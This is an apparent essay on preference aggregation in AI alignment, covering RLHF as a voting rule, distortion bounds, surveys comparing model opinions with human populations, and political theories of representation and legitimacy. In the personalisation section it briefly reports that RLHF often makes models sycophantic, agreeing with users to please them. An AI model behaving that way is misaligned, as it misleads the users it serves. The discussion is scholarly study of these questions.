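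Those 51 raters could also make A win under the Borda count by falsely claiming to prefer D to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have this incentive to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen rater decides.

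### Strong and weak preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80 of every 100 students lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about it and the other 20 gain 50 units. The average gain is 9.2 units, but students prefer the information in only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it a low score.

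Researchers have proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda count gives the right order if people's benefits vary around the average in the same random pattern for every answer. This condition is unlikely to hold when an answer matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

If each rater makes only one comparison, the data may not show whether opinion is clustered. Halpern and colleagues note that each answer can win half the time both in a population that doesn't care and in one divided equally into two passionate camps. A compromise would be harmless in the first population but might satisfy no one in the second. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to distinguish the two populations. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*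 (2026) instead uses the time each rater takes to choose as a clue to how strong the preference is.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, in a model with normally distributed data, RLHF recovers a weighted average of raters' preferences that gives more weight to raters who are less sure of their choices. Roughly, someone who is 60% sure of each choice gets 24 times the weight of someone who is 99% sure.

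### How much average benefit pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average utility users could have had, divided by the average the method gives them, in the worst case across all possible populations. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and β describes how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them.

For example, suppose 30% of users value answer X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 70% value Y at 0.2 and X at 0. If β is 5, the first group chooses X 99% of the time and the second chooses Y 73% of the time. Y then wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But X is worth 0.30 to the average user and Y only 0.14, so Y gives users less than half the benefit that X would.

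Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 when β is 5. For large β, the lowest possible guarantee is about β/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, and their upper limit for it grows with β². These results don't include the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, the size of the fitted scores matters as well as their order, and RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even be unlimited if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently.

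An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible guarantee, with or without the penalty. It trains the language model, without using scores, to produce answers that do as well as possible against the strongest competing set. When majorities are circular, the model picks at random among several answers. It would still choose Y in the example above, because Y wins most comparisons.

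How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on the population. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. This can't be true of every population, since Black's theorem guarantees a winner for single-peaked preferences. The paper also cites a result that RLHF follows majorities if each pair of answers has only one rater.

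The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently, but real reward models have to score new answers from features they share with old ones. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which violates the Pareto condition. As a crude example, suppose a reward model's scores can depend only on length, and raters usually prefer longer answers. The model will then score a long answer above a short one even where every rater chose the short one.

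All these results show what can happen in some population, but not how large the loss is for the users of any actual chatbot.

### Comparing models' opinions with people's

Two studies in 2023 established a common way to test whose views a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. Durmus and colleagues did something similar with international surveys. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), the results showed that OpenAI's models were closer to groups that resembled their raters, that models in general were closer to Western opinion, and that models' answers varied less than people's. Both studies compared models with groups, and the models they tested are now obsolete. Santurkar and colleagues also warned that multiple-choice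 answers might not predict what a model writes in conversation.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested conversational answers from 21 models. The researchers also asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations. For each request, one answer was balanced and two expressed opposite values. The researchers placed each person on the World Values Survey's two main axes by averaging that person's choices.

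In every country, people's positions centred on "balanced", with many people in each direction. But when the models answered in English, nearly all their positions favoured both secular values and personal autonomy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this combination matched only 41% of people. They compared the models with individuals using only two averages per person, so two people with the same position could have chosen quite different answers. They also used another AI model to classify the answers, which was 80 to 91% accurate on examples with known labels.

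Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored each answer by its average distance from the answers of everyone surveyed in a given country. On a yes/no question, this is the share of people who disagree with the model. When the models answered in English with no country mentioned, the average score was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the best possible answer usually scores above 0, because people disagree with each other. In a country split equally on a yes/no question, both answers score 0.5.

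Other studies compare models with political camps. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked Americans to judge answers on contentious issues and measured each side's approval. The usual answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's got much less approval from the two sides than other answers could. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six chatbots with the positions of Swedish parties and found no common style. GPT usually wrote balanced text, whereas Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote only in support of a proposal. An earlier American study with a similar method found that every model leaned towards the Democrats, so a model's apparent bias depends partly on which country's parties it is compared with.

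### Matching the averages but not the people

A model can match a population on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, ran the same survey many times on four small open models and treated each run as a respondent. With one prompting method, a Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as some Western countries' average answers are to each other. He also measured how answers go together, such as whether people who want a larger role for religion also think mothers of young children should stay at home. On this measure, the same model's distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between the human populations he compared ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

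Williams and colleagues studied how average answers vary together across ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They tried to make a language model answer like each group, either by describing the group in the prompt or by training the model on text by its members. Training better matched the groups' answers taken one at a time, but neither method reproduced how the answers vary together. The model was small and the study compared groups rather than individuals, so the results don't show whether any simulated person resembles a real one.

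Two studies from late 2026 compare models' answers with those of individual people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* measures distances between people's whole sets of answers in two US surveys. Six models simulating respondents matched the answers to individual questions, but their whole sets of answers didn't match those of real respondents. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, models predicted how particular people would answer. They made their largest errors on mostly the same questions as a method that predicts the average answer for everyone (a correlation of 0.71 across 133 questions). Their predictions also varied less than people's answers. Like the average airman, a set of average answers may fit no one. Both studies tested models imitating people, so they don't measure how close a model's usual opinions are to anyone's.

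### Why a model is not a pure aggregate

A model that simply combined the preferences of Zhang and colleagues' 15,000 participants would probably give more balanced answers than the 21 models did. But developers choose the raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't optimise for society's preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models and found that they consistently scored some social groups' opinions above others'. Different reward models also tended to favour the same groups.

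Raters can choose only from the answers they see. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. When the set has no traditional answer, even a perfectly representative group of raters can't show how many people want one.

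The instructions given to raters also affect the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness judgments and 25% for the model trained on both. Some developers also write a list of principles, often called a constitution, and train the model to follow it. Halpern and colleagues regard choosing the principles as another kind of aggregation, and note that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict.

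The result also depends on the original language model and on how strongly developers train it. In the simplest theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(strength × score). B's lead of 0.53 over A in the earlier example would multiply the odds of B over A by 1.7 at a strength of 1, and by about 200 at a strength of 10. Strong training can therefore cause nearly everyone to receive a compromise that scored only slightly higher. But if the original model almost never produced B, the trained model might still rarely produce it.

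### Several models, personal rewards and a range of views

Developers could divide raters into groups and train a reward model for each. In the example with four answers, one model would answer A and the other C, so everyone could have their first choice. However, someone has to define the groups, and each group's model is still a compromise among its members. Members' values may be hardly closer to each other's than to outsiders', as with people from the same country. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that avoids defining groups in advance by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters'.

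With several models, somebody must also decide which one answers. If the system picks between A and C at random, each person has an even chance of getting their last choice, and the average is 1.5 points, compared with 2 for B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) favours giving each group influence in proportion to its share of the population. That protects minorities better than majority rule does, but it gives some influence to groups whose aims nearly everyone else rejects.

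Another option is to treat disagreement as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. When the researchers judged answers by the bottom of the range, one version scored the harmful answer higher for only 13% of the trick prompts and was almost as accurate about helpfulness as the standard model. The drawback is similar to the minimax rule's. If the score depends on the most hostile 1% of judgments, a very small group can block an answer that everyone else wants.

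Personalised rewards adapt the model to each user. Because one person supplies little data, these methods describe each user with a few numbers and estimate those numbers from a handful of choices. This works well only if people's preferences vary along only a few dimensions. Telling a model only where the user lives has little effect. Wedgwood and colleagues found that it brought Gemini's answers closer to those of the user's country by 0.038 and moved Qwen's slightly further away.

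Even accurate personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, so some researchers want to limit it. *Position* reports that RLHF already often makes models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users to please them. Sycophancy could be part of the reason a personalised model is very close to its user's stated views. Personalisation also can't settle questions that need a single decision for everyone.

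A model could instead describe the range of reasonable views. People on every side might then find their own position in the answer, and the model wouldn't have to choose between them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than each side's approval of answers that favored it. But average approval on either side was rarely above 0.70 out of 1, and participants still had concerns about the balanced answers. Developers also have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, perhaps by setting a fixed minimum like the one *Position* proposes. And a model that can describe the range of views still needs a way to decide what to do when it has to act, for example when a user asks for help with something that half the population considers harmful.

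## Whether a compromise that nobody holds can be legitimate

Several of the rules described so far can produce a set of values that no member of the population holds. Someone who dislikes such a compromise might object to it like this:

1. Nobody holds these values.
2. So they represent nobody.
3. So they have no authority over anybody.

To judge the argument, we have to decide whether "near" should mean close to what people favour or close to what they can accept. Coherence also matters, because some compromises give each side its share by not following any single principle.

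This argument seems to count against ordinary laws too. Hardly anyone agrees with every law of their country, so those laws together are also a set of positions that nobody holds. Some philosophers accept this consequence. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff argued that people who obey a law just because it is the law give up their autonomy, and that only unanimous direct democracy avoids this. Anyone who thinks ordinary laws can bind people who disagree with them needs another reason to reject a compromise.

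Finding a real person who holds the compromise values wouldn't make the compromise much more legitimate. The average-voter rule always returns a ballot that somebody actually cast, but the other voters don't owe that person obedience just because her answers have the smallest total distance to theirs.

### Resembling people, acting for them and having their authority

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word. A portrait or a sample represents people by resembling them. A lawyer or a union negotiator represents people by acting for them, pursuing their interests and responding to what they want. Someone can also represent people because they authorised her to act in their name, whatever she then does.

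The second step of the argument works only if representing people means resembling them. A defence lawyer can represent a client who she thinks should go to prison, and a union negotiator can represent members who she privately thinks earn enough already. However, Pitkin thought that a representative who is persistently at odds with people's wishes owes them an explanation in terms of their interests.

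Even resemblance doesn't require an exact match. In the town that voted on three projects, no voter chose the winning combination, but it differed from each voter's ballot on only one project. And a sample resembles a divided population by including its disagreements, which is why people who want a parliament to mirror the country care about its whole membership. A single consistent set of values can't include those disagreements, whether it is a compromise or the values of one member.

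A computed compromise can be close to everyone's values without anyone having authorised it. The town's voters knew that their ballots would settle the matter. But the 2,160 economists who answered Weitzman's email about discount rates didn't authorise him to set one, and the people affected by the rate didn't authorise the economists.

### When the average politician is a poor delegate

Whether a compromise acts for people depends on how well it does on the things they care about, and its resemblance to them on a summary measure is a poor guide to this. Ahler and Broockman's *The Delegate Paradox* illustrates this with five constituents of Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman from California. In a 2009 survey, the five said how they would have voted on five bills before Congress.

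| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Schiff | A moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay claims | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Children's health insurance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Economic stimulus | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Clean energy | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Obamacare | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

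"Yes" is the liberal answer on each bill. The voters answered yes 72% of the time on average, the moderate answers yes 80% of the time, and Schiff answered yes every time. The moderate is therefore much closer to these voters than Schiff is on a left–right scale. But each bill had the support of a majority of the five voters, so Schiff voted with the majority each time. He disagrees with 7 of the voters' 25 answers, and the moderate disagrees with 8. (Ahler and Broockman's printed figure for the moderate implies 9, but the votes they list give 8.) Three of the five voters agree with Schiff on more bills than they do with the moderate.

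None of the five holds Schiff's set of positions, while Voter 2 holds exactly the moderate's set. Schiff's set still serves the group slightly better, with one fewer disagreement. This shows that the two measures can conflict, but not that the conflict matters much.

The same pattern appears nationally. Using surveys from 2008 to 2016 with about 240,000 responses, Ahler and Broockman worked out how a member of Congress would vote if she followed the majority in her district on every bill. These hypothetical members form two camps, much as real ones do, while the typical voter in most districts looks moderate. This happens because different voters make up the majority on each question, so one side often wins most of the questions in a district even though few people there take that side on everything.

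They also found that real members of Congress agree with their constituents on more issues than nearly all less polarised alternatives would. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the alternatives include every possible combination of votes, and a real moderate wouldn't choose a combination at random. Republicans voted with the majority in their district only 52% of the time, and Democrats 69%.

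In an experiment, 132 people chose between two imaginary politicians. One agreed with them on four issues but was far from them on the left–right scale. The other was close to them on the scale but disagreed with them on all four issues. Two thirds chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues. In another group, who saw both politicians marked on a liberal–conservative scale before choosing, 71% also chose the one who agreed with them on the issues. These choices are more extreme than real ones, since few candidates disagree with a voter about everything while sharing her overall position.

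### Are moderate voters really moderate?

The paradox arises only if people who look moderate hold strong views that point in different directions. Fowler, Hill and colleagues argue in *Moderates* (2023) that many of them simply hold moderate views. Someone who opposes both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 gives one liberal answer and one conservative answer, but both come from the same view in the middle. A moderate politician would match this person's views on each issue as well as on average.

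They fitted a statistical model to the policy answers of 285,485 Americans to see how common such people are. The model placed 72.8% of respondents on a single left–right scale. Another 20.7% had real opinions that didn't fit the scale, and 6.5% seemed to answer at random. When the contest changed from a moderate Republican against an extreme Democrat to an extreme Republican against a moderate Democrat, support for the Democrat rose by 6 to 8 percentage points more among moderates and people with unusual combinations of views than among liberals.

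Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, reply that the model was bound to find too many people who fit the scale. The model lets those people fall anywhere along a line but requires everyone with unusual views to cluster around a single point. If some voters are liberal on economics and conservative on social questions, and others are the reverse, the point can be near only one group, so the model tends to place the other group in the middle of the line and count its members as moderates. It did this in a simulated survey of 2,500 voters.

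This objection is a convincing criticism of the 72.8% figure, but it doesn't supply the correct one. Even Fowler and colleagues find that nearly half of the people whose scores are near the middle don't fit the scale. The newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that when Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party, most self-described moderates didn't want a centrist one. A language model sorted those answers into groups, so the result depends partly on where it drew the boundaries.

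The dispute also bears on how often nobody holds the majority set. By List's theorem, somebody would hold it if everyone's views fitted on a single line without exceptions. The more often people combine their views in unusual ways, the more independent questions there are, and the less likely it is that anyone's views match the majority on all of them. So where a moderate is a poor delegate, the best delegate's set of positions tends to be one that nobody holds.

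### Views that belong to a group

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have a view of its own. They say that a group which has to act, make promises and answer for them must avoid the contradictions of the discursive dilemma, so it must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject, or even one that none of them holds. The group's views still depend entirely on its members' views, but its answer to one question can depend on their answers to others.

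Pettit gives the example of a political party that votes in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. A different majority could decide each vote. To be believable, the party has to let its earlier decisions limit the later ones, even if most members would like to spend more. It would be odd to complain that the leader who then announces the party's policy speaks for nobody, because she speaks for the party.

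That is a good answer to the second step. It helps less with the third, because the party's policy binds its members mainly because they joined and can leave. Citizens can leave a country only with great difficulty, and nobody can leave humanity. A population that never set out to act together may also not be a group agent. If so, a consistent set of values computed from its members' answers becomes the group's view only when the members start to treat it as theirs.

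### Laws that split the difference

Suppose a society is divided over abortion, and its parliament allows it for women born in odd years and forbids it for women born in even years. Each side gets half of what it wants, but almost everyone finds the law absurd. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this example in *Law's Empire* (1986), where he called such laws "checkerboard" statutes and asked why people find them absurd.

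If fairness means that everyone should have equal influence, a law that gives each side a share looks fairer than one that gives the larger side everything. Such a law also isn't clearly unjust, because someone who thinks that banning abortion is unjust should prefer half a ban to a whole one. Dworkin compares this to being able to rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners. Justice doesn't require us to leave them all there, even if only luck decides which ones we save.

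Dworkin concluded that the law violates a separate ideal he called integrity. The state must appeal to one principle to justify allowing some women to have abortions and must reject that principle to justify stopping the others. He thought that a government should act on a single coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. His historical example of a violation is the original US Constitution, which counted three fifths of a state's slaves when allocating seats in Congress. He accepted arbitrary lines where no question of principle is at stake, such as when a town bans parking on alternate sides of the street on alternate days.

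We can measure how close such a law would be to people's views. Suppose 60% of people would allow abortion for everyone and 40% would allow it for no one. Suppose also that the law depends on the last digit of a woman's year of birth and allows abortion for six of the ten digits. Whether to allow abortion is then a separate yes/no question for each digit.

| | Allow for all ten | Allow for six |
|---|---|---|
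| People who hold exactly this | 60% | none |
| Disagreements for each person in the majority | 0 | 4 |
| Disagreements for each person in the minority | 10 | 6 |
| Average disagreements | 4 | 4.8 |

The checkerboard is further from people's views on average, but its largest distance from anyone's view is smaller, and it gives each side influence in proportion to its numbers. Integrity requires all ten answers to be the same, which leaves only two possible sets of answers. In this case, then, coherence rules out the proportionate compromise, and the outcome must be the actual view of one of the two camps.

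Robert Westmoreland, a critic of Dworkin, accepts part of his general approach to legal theory but denies that integrity is the only reason to condemn laws like this. One could defend that denial by pointing out that the woman born in an even year has a complaint of her own, because the state treats her worse than her sister for no reason that has anything to do with her. Treating like cases alike is arguably part of justice. The case of the prisoners doesn't show otherwise, because the rescuers couldn't save everyone, whereas the parliament could easily have written a law that treated both sisters the same.

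If that is right, a checkerboard law is wrong because of what it does to particular people, and a compromise that treats similar people similarly may escape the objection even if it combines ideas from rival moral views. Many countries allow abortion early in pregnancy and restrict it later. Such a law also falls between the two camps, but it can rest on a principle many people accept, that a foetus's moral status grows as it develops. In the American surveys from 2016 to 2018 that Fowler and colleagues used, 65% of people would have banned late abortions and 18% would have banned all abortions. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% wanted to ban late abortions but not all abortions.

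A legislator might vote for the same time limit only to split the difference. A law passes Dworkin's test if some coherent principle could justify it, so this legislator's motive needn't matter. But then people who are good at inventing principles could make many bargains pass. The test works well against laws that treat people differently by birth year because nobody can think of a reason for them. And if the only alternative to an unprincipled bargain is civil war, integrity may not be worth insisting on.

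### Opposing a law and accepting it

In 1962, the philosopher Richard Wollheim described a puzzle about a democrat who loses a vote. She thinks that policy A "is the policy that ought to be enacted" (Wollheim, quoted in *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox*, 2010). She also thinks that whatever the majority chooses ought to be enacted, and the majority chooses B. So she seems to believe that both A and B ought to be enacted, even though they are incompatible.

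One solution is to say that she wanted A only if most people did. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, objects that if everybody voted like that, there would be no majority to follow. He compares this to friends sharing a dish at a restaurant, each of whom will order whatever most of the others want. And real voters often keep opposing a law after it passes.

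Another solution is that she puts up with B only because resisting would be too great a burden. But then she would impose A on everyone if she had the power, which makes it doubtful that she is a democrat. González-Ricoy also cites a review by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people decide how far to defer to an authority mainly by whether its procedures seem fair. This finding doesn't settle whether people should decide that way.

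González-Ricoy's own solution is that the voter applies two standards, one for which policy is right and one for which policy has the right origin. The policy that wins the vote can fail the first and pass the second. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967) similarly suggests that the voter is answering two different questions. Justice Kennedy seems to have applied two standards in this way in *Fulminante*, when he accepted a holding he disagreed with.

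González-Ricoy gives three reasons to respect the origin of a law for its own sake. People reasonably disagree about what is just, overruling them treats them like children, and a political community may have a right to make its own mistakes. None of these reasons requires that anyone hold the winning view. If a ballot can bind the voters who lost on one proposition, it can bind voters who each lost on a different one, as the 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County did. The third step of the argument therefore fails, because the outcome's authority can come from how people reached it.

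The solution has limits that matter for some of the earlier cases. González-Ricoy assumes that everyone's input counts equally, that the losers can keep protesting, and that the decision affects only members of the community. A discount rate for the next 200 years fails the last condition, because most of the people it affects can't vote. Opponents of abortion would say that a vote on abortion also fails it. And a voter can accept that B has the right origin but still refuse to obey it if it is monstrous enough, so the second standard can't always take priority.

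### Fair procedures and reasons for each person

Accounts of legitimacy differ over where authority comes from. On procedural accounts, a decision is legitimate if people made it in the right way. The lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division* quote a definition that involves first listing the ideals a procedure should meet, then judging how justifiable a decision is by how far the procedure met them. On the other kind of account, authority requires reasons that each person could accept from her own point of view, or at least couldn't reasonably reject.

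Nida-Rümelin, in *Zur Philosophie der Demokratie*, quotes Thomas Nagel, whose ideal is that every citizen should be able to authorise the use of state power. Citizens do this by accepting the principles, institutions and procedures that determine how the state will use its power, not by authorising each decision in detail. On this view, a person can have good reason to accept a system that often decides against her.

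To see where the accounts differ, suppose a region with two languages has to choose one policy for its schools. Seventy percent of people want all lessons in one language, and thirty percent want them all in the other. Teaching half the lessons in each is nobody's favourite policy, but everyone could accept it. The thirty percent couldn't accept schools that used only the majority's language.

| | First language only | Half in each |
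|---|---|---|
| People who favour it most | 70 | 0 |
| People who can accept it | 70 | 100 |
| Distance to the nearest person | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average distance | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Distance here is the gap between the share of lessons taught in the first language under a policy and the share a person wants. The policy that thirty people find intolerable does better on both distances.

On a procedural account, which policy is legitimate depends on the procedure used, and procedures that count everyone equally can give different results. A simple majority vote between the two policies gives first-language schools, by 70 to 30 if the larger group votes for its favourite. Approval voting gives half in each language, by 100 to 70. A proceduralist can add that a vote isn't fair if the same thirty people lose every time, as often happens with language groups, since few people change their first language.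 But that objection judges a procedure partly by its results.

An account that requires a policy to be justified to each person clearly favours teaching half the lessons in each language. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares individuals' objections to different principles instead of adding them up. A child in the smaller group who never has a lesson in her own language has a stronger objection than a child in the larger group who has half of hers in another. Her objection is just as strong even though seventy people hold the other policy as their own.

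It is hard to decide which objections should count. If any objection counts, one person who can't bear to hear the second language in a classroom can block the compromise, just as one person can block a blend on the strict reading of CBV. If only reasonable objections count, someone has to decide what is reasonable, and people disagree about that too. Acceptance alone also doesn't show that a compromise is fair, because people may accept it only out of fear of something worse. In Cederborg's example, 99% of people would accept a bargain that gave everything to the other 1% for this reason. So what people would have faced if they had refused an outcome matters more than whether it is within everyone's acceptance range.

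On either account, it matters very little that nobody favours teaching half the lessons in each language. It would matter if it were a sign, for example, that the procedure had ignored the votes or that no principle could support the result. But a principle can support bilingual schools, since they would let every child understand her neighbours. That reason wouldn't support a rule that sent children born in odd years to schools teaching in one language and the others to schools teaching in the other, even though the rule could divide the lessons just as evenly.

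### Fair principles for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into a machine. Even if developers found the true theory, people who disagreed with it would have good reason to object to others imposing it on them. On this view, the legitimacy of a compromise depends on whether people can accept it, and largely not on how close it is to anyone's own values.

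He considered three ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that different moral traditions already share for their own reasons, with human rights as the most likely candidate. Another is to ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own position in society. The last is to combine people's views by voting or discussion.

Each approach has weaknesses. The values everyone shares may be too few or too vague to guide a decision. For example, two people who both put security first can still disagree about guns. Combining views brings back all the problems of aggregation. The veil of ignorance can lead to different answers. Rawls thought people behind it would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare.

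Gabriel and several colleagues, led by Laura Weidinger, later tested the veil in experiments with about 2,500 people. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group play a harvesting game in which some players had better positions than others. Those who didn't know their own position chose to have the assistant help the worst-off players more often than those who did. They also tended to stand by that choice after learning their position.

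That is some evidence that people can endorse a principle that leaves them worse off. But it comes from one question about how to share gains in a game, and the veil hid only the participants' positions. People who disagree about abortion or religion aren't protecting a position that a veil could hide. If the veil also hid their convictions, they might agree on a principle and then reject it once they remembered what they believed.

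In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put even more weight on procedure. They argue that an AI system should follow principles that come from a fair process, because its developers owe a justification to everyone it affects, including people who never use it. An AI that does exactly what its user wants, or that is merely helpful and harmless by its developer's standards, doesn't provide that justification.

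Supporters of CEV could object that a fair process among present people may settle on principles that wiser people would be ashamed of. Slave-owning societies had procedures that their participants often thought fair. Gabriel and Keeling can reply that a process which excluded slaves wasn't fair to everyone it affected. But a process that includes everyone may still settle on bad principles, and the people in it may not be able to tell.

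A more practical objection is that nobody has run such a process for the whole world. Until somebody does, a developer who says that everyone could reasonably accept its principles is predicting what people would agree to, much as CEV would. The participants who endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements had at least read them, but they were only judging a text, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to live under it.
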